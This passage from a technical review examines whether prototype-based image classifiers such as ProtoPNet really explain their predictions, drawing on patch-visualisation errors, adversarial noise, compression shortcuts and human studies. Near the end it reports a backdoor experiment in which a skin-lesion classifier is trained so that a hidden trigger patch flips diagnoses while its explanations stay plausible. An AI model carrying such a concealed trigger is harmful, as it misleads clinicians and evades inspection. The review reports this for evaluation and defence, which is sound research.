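Case B has the closer activations, but it matches on a unit that hardly affects the predicted class. Comparing contributions instead selects case A. Keane and colleagues report that this helps the nearest-neighbour model mimic the network. One reason is that the contributions add up to the class's score, apart from any constant, so inputs with similar contributions must have similar scores. Like the vote on malignancy probabilities, a twin that compared only the totals could copy the network closely without showing which features mattered.

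Keane and Kenny's definition excludes systems in which a network extracts features and a case-based model then makes the prediction. Of the 90 papers they read in full, only 34 described true twin systems, and most of the others described this kind of pipeline. ProtoPNet would fall outside the definition for the same reason. The distinction gives a practical test for whether a case-based explanation is built in or added, which is to ask what determines the label:

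| Arrangement | What determines the label | Case-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on malignancy probabilities | The nearest cases | Built in |
| KMEx used as the classifier | The nearest prototype | Built in |
| KMEx prototypes shown beside the original network | The original network | Added |
| Twin system | The network | Added |
| Representer points | The last layer, whose weights equal a sum over examples | Added, but exact under the theorem's conditions |

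The same KMEx prototypes can be intrinsic or post-hoc explanations, depending on which model the hospital uses. Representer points are harder to categorize. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* covers them among post-hoc methods but notes that they could count as intrinsic because they require a particular training set-up.

The test shows whether the cases decide the prediction, not whether people can understand why the cases are similar. In the vote on malignancy probabilities, the explanation is built in, but people can't understand what makes the cases similar. The house-price twin's explanation is added to the network and could misrepresent it, but a buyer can see that two houses are similar in size and location.

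### Constraints that the construction lacks

Advocates can fairly reply that ProtoPNet does much more than attach a vote to a finished black box. It trains the encoder and prototypes together, limits the number of prototypes and compares parts of images. These constraints might make the similarity easier to understand, or they might only change how the embeddings are arranged.

Joint training mainly changes the arrangement. ProtoPNet's training losses pull images towards prototypes of their own class and away from the others, and the black box's output is already grouped very well in this way. With prototypes at 0.93 and 0.10, the four stored scans have an average squared distance of 0.0004 from the prototype of their own class and 0.69 from the other. The losses would not show that the embedding is a finished diagnosis.

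Other models add terms meant to keep the prototypes different from one another. These terms also act on the latent space, and Gautam and colleagues found that adding them did not necessarily make the prototypes cover more human-labelled attributes. They examined the training images closest to each model's prototypes, using photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. With 12 or more prototypes, ProtoPNet never captured more than 32 attributes. When they applied KMEx to the encoders of ProtoPNet and the other models, the number captured kept rising as they added prototypes.

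Advocates do not always insist on joint training. Rudin and colleagues' overview of modern case-based reasoning includes deep k-nearest neighbours, which searches the layers of an already trained network.

Limiting the number of cases makes the vote easier to read. A person could look at all 50 prototypes of a ten-class KMEx model, and a developer could test each one on altered images. But the limit does not affect what the encoder responds to. The vote on malignancy probabilities needs only two prototypes, and it still does not show why a scan scored 0.93.

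Comparing parts makes the similarity clearer. If a prototype matches one region of a photograph, and the embedding of that region depends mainly on the pixels inside it, then the rest of the photograph can explain little of the match. A user who wants to know how two birds are similar therefore has fewer possibilities to consider, whereas a single probability for the whole scan doesn't narrow the possibilities.

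Even so, a developer could repeat the construction for each part. She could train a black box to estimate the probability of each of the 200 bird species from a single patch, then use those probabilities as the patch's embedding. The classifier would match one bird's head with another's when the black box gave them similar probabilities. Users would know which part of the bird produced each score, but not what the black box responded to in that part.

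## Do the displayed patches show what produced the similarity score?

Users learn more from matched parts of images than from matched whole images, provided that the displayed patches are the parts the model compared. Such an explanation can fail in three ways. For example, ProtoPNet might give a woodpecker's head a high similarity to a stored head. First, the comparison might be sensible, but the software that draws the patches might put its box around a nearby branch. Second, the box might be right, but the score might collapse when someone saves the photograph in a different file format. Third, the box might be right and the score stable, but the two patches might have nothing in common that a person could recognise.

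Better software can fix a faulty drawing without changing the model. The other two faults come from the encoder, so developers would have to retrain or redesign it.

### How a 7-by-7 grid becomes a box on a photograph

ProtoPNet never cuts the photograph into patches. It computes one similarity score for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid and then draws a patch as follows:

1. Take the 49 scores for one prototype.
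2. Enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 pixels, using smooth curves to fill in the values between the original scores.
3. Keep the 5% of pixels with the highest values and draw the smallest rectangle that contains them.

A compact square of those pixels would be about 50 pixels wide. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) points out that the box can land in the wrong place when several cells have nearly equal scores, even though only the highest score enters the vote. The paper adds that the smooth enlargement makes the map look as if the model had scored every pixel, when all 50,176 values come from 49 cell scores.

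A cell in the grid can depend on an area of the photograph, called its receptive field, that is much larger than the patch at the same position. The second step nevertheless assumes that a cell in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the photograph. VGG13, an older image network, has ten layers of 3-by-3 filters and halves the width and height of its grid after every second layer. A filter in the first layer covers 3 pixels across, and the second layer extends this to 5. Each halving doubles the distance between neighbouring units, so each filter adds 4 pixels after the first halving and 32 after the fourth. By the end, a cell in the middle of the grid can depend on a square 156 pixels wide, which has almost 24 times the area of the 32-by-32 square that the cell appears to occupy.

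Cells near the edge have smaller receptive fields because part of the square falls outside the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues calculate that the receptive field covers an average of 33.5% of the image for VGG13 and 70.4% for VGG19. For most encoders used in ProtoPNet and its successors, it covers 100%, so every cell can depend on every pixel. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call the mismatch between the displayed patch and the pixels that can affect the score "spatial explanation misalignment" and propose ways to measure and reduce it.

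*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proves with a tiny network that a cell's position need not match that of the pixels that determine its value. The input is a 3-by-3 image with one bright pixel in the top left corner. The first layer copies every pixel one step down and to the right, so the bright pixel moves to the centre. The second layer shifts the image again but keeps only every other position, leaving a 2-by-2 grid with a bright cell at the bottom right. Enlarging this grid highlights the bottom right of the image, where every pixel is dark.

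Image encoders are not designed to shift their inputs like this. The proof shows that enlargement is not guaranteed to work in general, but finding out how far off the boxes are requires measurements on trained models.

### Testing the boxes by blacking out pixels

If a map shows which pixels produced a similarity score, blacking out those pixels should lower the score. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested this on ProtoPNet and on ProtoTree, a related model that uses its similarity scores to choose a path through a decision tree. They blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1%, up to 2% of the image, and divided the new score by the original at each step. An average ratio of 1 means the pixels did not matter, and a ratio near 0 means the score depended heavily on them.

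They compared enlargement with two saliency methods that trace the score back through the encoder. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over several noisy copies of the image. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP), from *This looks more like that* (2021), divides the similarity score among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer, down to the pixels. As a baseline, they also blacked out pixels chosen by a random map.

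In each cell of this table, the first number is for the training images that supplied the prototypes and the second is for patches of test images. All four models use a ResNet-50 encoder.

| Model and photographs | Enlargement | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
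| ProtoTree, birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

Enlargement was barely better than choosing pixels at random for ProtoTree. It was much better than random for ProtoPNet on cropped birds, where it was not far behind the other methods. Xu-Darme and colleagues think cropping explains this, because the highlighted area is likely to fall on the bird when the bird fills the image.

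The rows for the two models are not directly comparable, because the models convert distances into scores differently. A prototype starts with a distance of zero on the photograph that supplied it. In ProtoPNet, with ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.19 reduces the score to a fifth of its maximum. ProtoTree's score is exp(−d²), so the same distance leaves it at 83% of its maximum. Part of the gap between the models may therefore come from the formulas.

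This sensitivity also makes it harder to tell how much of the image a prototype uses. With ResNet-50, blacking out the pixels PRP ranked highest, on average less than 2% of the image, was enough to reduce the scores of ProtoPNet's prototypes by 80%. Xu-Darme and colleagues infer that in practice the cell probably depends on an area about that small, even though it can depend on the whole image. But the drop shows only that those pixels were necessary for a high score, and blacking out a different 2% might have lowered it too.

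### Birds that the boxes missed

A box in the wrong place can make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues used outlines of the birds to check how many patches seemed to show background. They counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped with the bird. The table again gives prototypes first and test patches second:

| Model | Encoder | Enlargement | SmoothGrads | PRP |
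|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 8.7% / 14.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 2.1% / 8.8% | 0.9% / 6.1% | 1.4% / 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet | VGG19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 11.3% / 19.9% | 10.0% / 16.6% |

More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show branches, sky or other background with enlargement, but only one did with PRP. Someone who trusted the original drawings might have rejected the model for a fault it did not have.

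The correction was much smaller for ProtoPNet. With VGG19, 10% of the prototypes still fell on the background according to PRP, so that model may really have learned some background features. The saliency methods also gave different results for ProtoTree's test patches, where the share of background was 0.5% with PRP and 14.5% with SmoothGrads. PRP did better in the blackout test, which is a reason to prefer its figure, but nobody has an independent record of the pixels each score depended on.

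Drawings can also hide a real bias. *This looks more like that* describes an experiment in which researchers added an artificial mark to half of the stop signs in a set of traffic-sign images, then trained a network on them. The network could therefore recognise stop signs by the mark instead of the sign itself. ProtoPNet's own maps suggested that only 2 of the 10 stop-sign prototypes had learned the mark, but the PRP maps tended to be more accurate. A developer who relied on ProtoPNet's maps could remove those two prototypes, retrain the vote, and leave others that respond to the mark. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, cite the experiment as evidence that imprecise drawings can conceal a bias.

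The problem probably extends beyond these two models. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet share code with ProtoPNet, including its enlargement step.

### Measuring each pixel's contribution

PRP improves the maps without changing the trained model. Wolf and colleagues propose a different method, ProtoPFaith, which divides the distance between a prototype and its closest cell among the pixels of the image. They require the pixels' contributions to add up to the total change in the distance, and a pixel that cannot affect the distance to receive zero. They prove that ProtoPNet's maps fail both requirements.

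Their method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose an image has two pixels, A and B. Revealing A alone raises the similarity score by 3, revealing B alone raises it by 1, and revealing both raises it by 6. A adds 3 if revealed first and 5 if revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. B adds 1 if revealed first and 3 if revealed second, so its value is 2. The two values add up to the full increase of 6.

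An exact calculation for a 224-by-224 image would have to consider 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ combinations of visible pixels. Wolf and colleagues approximate it by turning the trained network into a probabilistic one that estimates the average effect of many combinations at once. They also remove ProtoPNet's logarithm, so the vote adds up weighted distances directly. They agree with advocates that such a vote is faithful to the distances, but they object to the maps that are supposed to explain those distances.

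To test the maps, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from each prototype's source image and measured how much the distance grew. A more negative score means that the removed pixels mattered more:

| Images | ProtoPNet's maps | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.0014 | −8.82 |

The scores differ by a factor of more than 1,000 in every row, but the size of that factor depends heavily on measuring distances instead of similarity scores. Suppose removing one set of pixels raised the squared distance from 0 to 0.0004, and removing another raised it to 4, which is 10,000 times as large. ProtoPNet's original score would fall from 9.2 to 7.6 in the first case and to 0.2 in the second, a drop less than six times as large. The test also suits Shapley values, which are themselves averages of the effects of hiding or revealing pixels.

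Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the new maps are harder to read. They report that many of the maps include large areas of background and that the prototypes represent most of the image instead of one small part. If they are right, the box around a woodpecker's head was easy to understand partly because it left out most of what affected the score. On chest X-rays, ProtoPNet placed almost all of its prototypes in the background. ProtoPFaith's maps covered parts of the lungs, but all its prototypes also encoded general anatomy such as the heart and spine.

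### Limiting what each cell can see

Developers can also change the encoder so that a cell cannot depend on the whole image. Carmichael and colleagues do this in PixPNet by cutting off the encoder at an earlier layer, before the receptive fields grow too large. They then calculate and draw the exact region that each cell can depend on. In the version with the smallest fields, each is at most 76 pixels wide.

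They tested the drawings by starting with an image of random pixels and restoring the original pixels in order of importance. The better the map, the fewer pixels the model should need before the similarity score returns to its original value. These results are for uncropped bird photographs:

| Encoder and cut-off point | Average share of image per cell | Accuracy | Pixels needed with PixPNet's map | Pixels needed with enlargement |
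|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

PixPNet's accuracy is competitive with that of similar models, but it drops when prototypes are confined to small regions, even though Carmichael and colleagues say that the model improves interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy". The most accurate version reached 81.8%, but each of its cells can depend on the entire image, so it does not confine a prototype to a part of the bird. Reducing the average region to 9.7% of the image lowered accuracy by 6.4 points.

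In return, users know that changing pixels outside the region cannot change that cell's score, which neither PRP nor ProtoPFaith can guarantee. But users can't tell from this guarantee which pixels inside the region mattered. If the region contains a head and a piece of bark, the score could come from either.

The same experiments are less favourable to PRP. With a shortened ResNet-18, the model needed 4.1% of the pixels with PixPNet's map, 25.4% with PRP and 96.8% with enlargement. With a shortened ResNet-50, it needed 72.8%, 100% and 97.8% respectively, so PRP did slightly worse than enlargement, the method it was designed to replace. A saliency method that performs well on one encoder may not do so on another.

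PRP and ProtoPFaith are also hard to reconcile with the claim that case-based classifiers need no separate explanation. Both are saliency methods that developers apply to a trained network, and Rudin objected that such maps show which part of an image a network used but not what it did with that part. An advocate could reply that here the methods only have to locate the source of one similarity score, because the vote shows how that score affected the prediction. This is reasonable, but it makes the displayed patch a post-hoc explanation, which can be wrong even when the vote is exact.

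### Changes that people cannot see

Even if a displayed patch marked exactly the region that produced the score, the score might not reflect anything people can see. Hoffmann and colleagues added noise to an image of a bird that moved a head prototype's match to the bird's stomach without changing the predicted species. The noise altered each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. An optimiser adjusted it in 40 small steps to raise the prototype's score at the stomach and lower it at the head.

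The main text gives only three selected examples, one for each encoder, so it doesn't show how often the method works. In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues report a test on 200 randomly chosen photographs that the model had classified correctly. For each photograph, they took the five highest-scoring prototypes and tried to make each one match a different place more strongly. This worked for at least one of the five prototypes for 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

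In one sense, the explanation was still faithful, because after the noise was added, the cell over the stomach had the highest score and the model used it. But the result does show that the score is fragile. The model also may not have mistaken a stomach for a head, since a ResNet cell over the stomach can depend on pixels elsewhere in the photograph, including those of the head.

Training on deliberately altered photographs reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points, which few developers would accept. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18, and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

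The compression experiment requires no attacker, only training photographs of 100 species that carry faint traces of JPEG compression. Hoffmann and colleagues tested each model on photographs that had the same pattern of compression, and again on the originals:

| Encoder | Test photographs compressed as in training | Original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
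| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The original photographs differ for only half of the species. If ResNet-18 stayed about 80% accurate on the other half, its accuracy on the affected species must have fallen to roughly 9%. The model had probably learned that a compressed photograph belonged to one of 100 species, which made the task easier as long as the compression traces were present.

In the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues examined, removing the compression lowered the similarity scores and changed which prototypes scored highest. A user looking at the explanation for a compressed photograph would have seen part of one bird next to a similar part of another, with nothing to suggest that file compression had affected the scores.

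This is a more serious problem than a fragile score. The compression traces reliably indicated the species in the training data, and the encoder treated two patches as similar partly because both had them. People can understand compression, but they could not find its traces by looking at the patches.

Developers can reduce this problem by compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species. With ResNet-18, accuracy after this change was 76.3% on the original photographs and 74.7% on those with the earlier pattern of compression. The similarity scores also became less erratic, though the problem did not disappear. But developers must already suspect that compression matters to use this fix, and an explanation should help them discover that kind of thing.

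Hoffmann and colleagues find the result with deliberate noise unsurprising, since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to such noise. They suspect that noise in ultrasound and magnetic resonance images could cause the same problem as compression, but did not test this.

### Recognising birds by their resemblance to cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, asked whether a model's prototypes have to resemble its inputs at all. They used ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet whose encoder is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of small tiles. Their procedure was:

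1. Train the model to identify the usual 200 bird species.
2. Run photographs of cars through its encoder.
3. Replace each bird prototype with the most similar embedding from the car photographs.
4. Train the model further on the birds, so that it can adapt to the new prototypes.

They repeated the procedure with photographs of 13 bird species that were not among the 200. The models' accuracy at identifying birds was:

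| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the best encoder, replacing every bird part with a car part lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. In one explanation, the main reason for identifying a least auklet was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

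Thinking of the prototypes as landmarks helps explain this. A walker who knows her distance from three landmarks that are not in a line can find her position on a map, whether they are churches or petrol stations. Similarly, a model can use an image's similarities to many fixed points to work out where the image lies in the latent space. The last layer can then learn which combinations of similarities go with each species. ProtoViT's 2,000 prototypes gave it plenty of these points.

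The experiment shows that the same voting procedure, with nearly the same accuracy, can produce explanations that no ornithologist would accept. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes mean anything to people. The experiment does not show that the original bird prototypes were meaningless, because a model that sensibly compared heads with heads could still work after someone replaced its reference points.

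Some of the car matches do look sensible. The model matched blue birds with blue cars, and one prototype linked black wings to black car doors. Those scores may have depended on colour, which people could understand. Baniecki and Biecek warn against drawing this conclusion from the pictures, because people who look for a resemblance tend to find one. The same caution applies when both patches show birds, but fewer people will think of it, because a wing from the wrong species is easier to miss than a headlight.

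A related problem affects models that display pictures generated from their prototypes. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) decodes prototypes for handwritten digits into images, and reports that a prototype can look like one digit while the network treats it as another.

Baniecki and Biecek also tested PIP-Net, which has no stored prototype vectors to replace. They trained it to change its diagnosis of a skin lesion whenever a small trigger patch appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping the image's embeddings close to those of the same image without the trigger so that the explanation would hardly change. With a ConvNeXt encoder, the trigger changed 91.0% of the diagnoses, and accuracy on images without the trigger fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%.

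When the attack succeeded, the highlighted patches showed plausible parts of the skin and not the trigger. The attack did not always work, and the explanation sometimes revealed the trigger. But inspecting the prototypes in advance would not have exposed the attack, because none of the images illustrating them contained a trigger. An attacker needs access to the model's training, so the risk is greatest when a hospital obtains a finished model from someone else.

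### Why fragility matters more in an explanation

Defenders can reply that all deep networks are fragile. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, noise designed to change the label, and no stronger than that in the stomach experiment, reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy from 75.8% to zero. Attackers can manipulate post-hoc explanations too, as Baniecki and Biecek note, so a hospital would gain nothing by replacing a case-based classifier with a black box and a saliency map. The vote also remains an accurate account of the calculation in all these experiments, because the model still adds up the scores it reports.

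This reply is a good answer to the claim that fragility makes case-based classifiers worse than other networks. But advocates recommend case-based classifiers because their explanations are supposed to be more reliable than post-hoc ones. If invisible changes can alter both kinds of explanation, that advantage is limited to the vote.

Errors in explanations are also harder to detect than errors in predictions. A developer can calculate how often the classifier predicts the wrong species, but she has no list of correct explanations to compare with the patches. She can test a patch by altering the image, but the result may depend on how she alters it.

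Users need an explanation most when a classifier gets the right labels for the wrong reason. If a hospital's most seriously ill patients come from a clinic that compresses its X-rays, a case-based classifier could learn to recognise the compression. It could then do well on new scans from the same clinics while its explanations showed one diseased lung beside another. A doctor would see no reason for concern in either the accuracy or the patches. The fault might appear only when the clinic changed its software and the model began to miss sick patients.

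## Do the displayed cases help people predict or check the model?

Calling a model interpretable implies that people can understand how it works. If that is true of a case-based classifier, someone who sees its cases should be able to predict its output, or at least notice when it is wrong. According to *This looks like what?*, researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable partly because its prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data, and testing whether they do requires experiments with people.

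Researchers have set participants three tasks: predicting the model's output, judging whether that output is correct, and classifying more accurately with the model's help. Only the prediction task directly tests whether people understand the model. Someone can succeed at one task and fail at the others. With the toy penguin classifier, a reader who adds up the weighted scores can predict the output "royal penguin" without knowing whether the bird is one. An ornithologist can reject a wrong label without looking at the scores. Someone who can't predict the output or judge it will still improve by copying a more accurate model.

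### Judging predictions without knowing the species

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. It compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that display heatmaps: GradCAM, a post-hoc method, and BagNet, a model that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. It hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. A group without explanations would have had no basis for answering, so it used random guessing as the baseline.

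In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. These are the results for birds:

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

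Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, so they were not checking the models reliably. ProtoPNet's patches did help them detect some errors, since the gap between how often they accepted correct and wrong predictions was largest with ProtoPNet.

In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four species and picked the one they thought was correct. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, they were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. With GradCAM they were right 71.2% of the time on correctly classified photographs, but only 26.4% on misclassified ones. The comparison is rough because each method had its own interface. For ProtoTree, which can take ten steps to reach a label, participants made only the last two decisions.

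With ProtoTree, participants' overall accuracy was 53.6% on the agreement task and 52.8% in a version where they marked the first step they disagreed with. Neither result let Kim and colleagues conclude that people did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants understood decision trees, answering 86.5% of the questions about a simple one correctly. The matches are a more likely source of the difficulty, because the correlation between people's similarity ratings and ProtoTree's scores was only 0.06.

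ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable across photographs, so Kim and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks. Neither was statistically significant, and they concluded that ProtoPNet's similarity judgements also differ from people's. But the p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 are what these correlations would give with ten data points, and with so few points a moderate relationship can easily fail to reach significance. Kim and colleagues also seem to have expected a negative correlation, perhaps because the best match had rank 1. If so, −0.52 is weak evidence of some agreement.

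Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

### Testing the prototype, the match and the vote

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several of HIVE's choices. HIVE used fine-grained rating scales, which people apply inconsistently, and ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can cover more than the region that matched. It also hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, whereas the model combines the scores of all its prototypes.

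They asked online workers, who first had to pass a qualification test, about ProtoPNet and five related models. The photographs showed birds, cars, and members of the cat and dog families. Separate experiments covered three questions:

- Does the marked region of the prototype show a relevant part of the subject? Workers saw two prototypes at a time and could accept either, both or neither.
- Do the prototype and the matching region show the same thing? Workers judged pairs of matches in the same way.
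- Which class did the model choose? Workers saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes and guessed.

| Model | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Model's choice guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
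| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People recognised most of the prototypes but rejected most of the matches, even for TesNet, whose prototypes they almost always accepted. They may have rejected some matches because of how the image regions were drawn. Davoodi and colleagues replaced the rectangles with outlines of the most active area, but they took that area from the model's heatmap, which can highlight the wrong part of the image.

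The 96.0% for ProtoPNet is weaker evidence that people understand the model than it appears, because each prototype came with a class number and a relative score. Suppose three prototypes belong to class 17, with scores of 100%, 91% and 84%, and two belong to class 42, with scores of 96% and 70%. A participant can answer "17" without looking at the photographs. The experiment shows that people can follow the vote, as advocates say, but it does not test whether they understand the similarities.

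Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the top ten prototypes alone gave the same label as the full model. This favours models that normally need more than ten. ProtoPool kept only 12% of its original decisions on birds with ten prototypes, and 39% with 100 of its 202. Its prototypes can also belong to several classes, which made the vote harder to follow even on the selected images.

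### Predicting what the model will do next

In a stricter test, people predict outputs that the explanation does not give away. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student worked with one of five types of explanation at a time. One type came from a prototype model, which showed the closest stored case and the features that mattered most to the match.

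For new inputs, the procedure was:

1. Students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 other inputs.
3. They studied the original 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They repeated the predictions from step 2.

In a separate test, students saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. They did this before and after seeing an explanation of the original prediction. Hase and Bansal balanced the examples so that students could not succeed by guessing the true label.

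With prototype explanations, students' accuracy at predicting the model's output was 9.5 points higher on altered inputs (p = 0.032) and 2.6 points lower on new inputs, though the second difference was not statistically significant. In one altered review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The prototype explanation listed "but" and "funny" as important to the match, and the altered review kept both words. Of the six answers from students who saw either this explanation or one from LIME, a post-hoc method, five correctly said that the prediction would stay positive, up from three.

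The gain on altered inputs is the best evidence here that cases help people predict a model, but it is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 points. Hase and Bansal also ran ten comparisons, testing five methods in two ways. If none of the methods worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The explanation also listed important features, so the stored case may not have caused the gain.

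*Proto-lm* (2023) found that people could reproduce a text model's outputs better with its actual prototypes than with randomly chosen ones. But people saw the prototypes for the same input they had to classify, so a positive prototype could reveal a positive output. Hase and Bansal avoided this by testing people on different inputs from the ones they explained.

They also asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. The ratings did not predict whether students later answered correctly, so a developer can't tell which explanations are useful just by asking people to rate them.

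### Accepting and rejecting labels

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) analysed answers from 709 online participants, about 60 for each type of explanation on each dataset. Participants saw an image, the model's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Half of the labels were wrong.

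One group saw no explanation. Another saw up to five neighbours from a classifier in which the 20 nearest training images vote. Other groups used classifiers that re-rank the 50 nearest images by comparing five pairs of patches, then let the top 20 vote, and boxes marked the matched patches. All these explanations were built in, because the images shown had taken part in the vote.

On ImageNet, which consists largely of familiar objects and animals, people did best with no explanation. They were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% with neighbours and 78.9% with the better of the two patch classifiers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which reanalyses two earlier studies in which people classified text, suggests a possible reason. Explanations, including similar examples, improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive. They helped little with judging sentiment,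 where they contained hardly any information that people lacked. Most people likewise need no help to recognise everyday objects.

The matched patches helped with birds, which are harder. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the reported figures, show how often people's decisions would be right if each classifier's errors were as rare as in its ordinary test results and people behaved as they did in the study.

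| What participants saw | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Right decisions in the study | Right decisions at the usual error rate | Accepting every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 83.0% | 85.8% |
| Neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| Matched patches (best version) | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 80.5% | 83.3% |

People rejected the most errors when they saw matched patches. The boxes marking the patches helped, since accuracy fell to 65.7% when participants saw the same images without them. Whole-image neighbours made people more trusting, and participants who saw them missed two-thirds of the wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that neighbours look like the input whether or not the label is right, whereas boxes on uninformative background give people a reason to doubt the label.

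But the ranking reverses when errors are rare, as they are in ordinary use, because people who saw patches also rejected 14% of the correct labels. They would then do slightly worse than someone who accepted every label. Patches would suit a hospital where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, and neighbours might suit a birdwatching app. The groups also saw different images and predictions, so some of the differences may be due to the classifiers rather than the explanations.

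### Prototypes in medical work

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested an adapted ProtoPNet with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. They estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head, with 65 images in each of three stages. The participants worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw both its estimate and its prototypes in the third.

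Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the prototypes. The second drop was not statistically significant, and because the stages always came in the same order, practice might account for some of it. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying its estimate every time.

Individual results varied widely around the average. With prototypes, six participants improved by up to 7.1 days and four got worse by up to 4.6 days. Those who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve. One participant found the prototypes confusing because the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Average confidence rose slightly when the prototypes appeared, but trust in the model did not change significantly.

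*Proto-Caps* shows more clearly the harm a persuasive explanation can do. It describes a test in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules. They saw the model's prediction alone, with scores for the nodule's features, or with those scores and matching prototypes. Explanations improved their diagnoses when the model was right and tended to make them worse when it was wrong. One would expect this if explanations made the radiologists more willing to follow the model but no better at spotting its mistakes.

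Studies of this kind need to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation, as Nicolson and colleagues did. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites human results on two datasets that rank neighbours above both saliency explanations and a control condition. But in the paper's own version of the comparison, the control includes no prediction from the model, so any advantage over it could come from the prediction alone.

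### Neighbours attached to a black box

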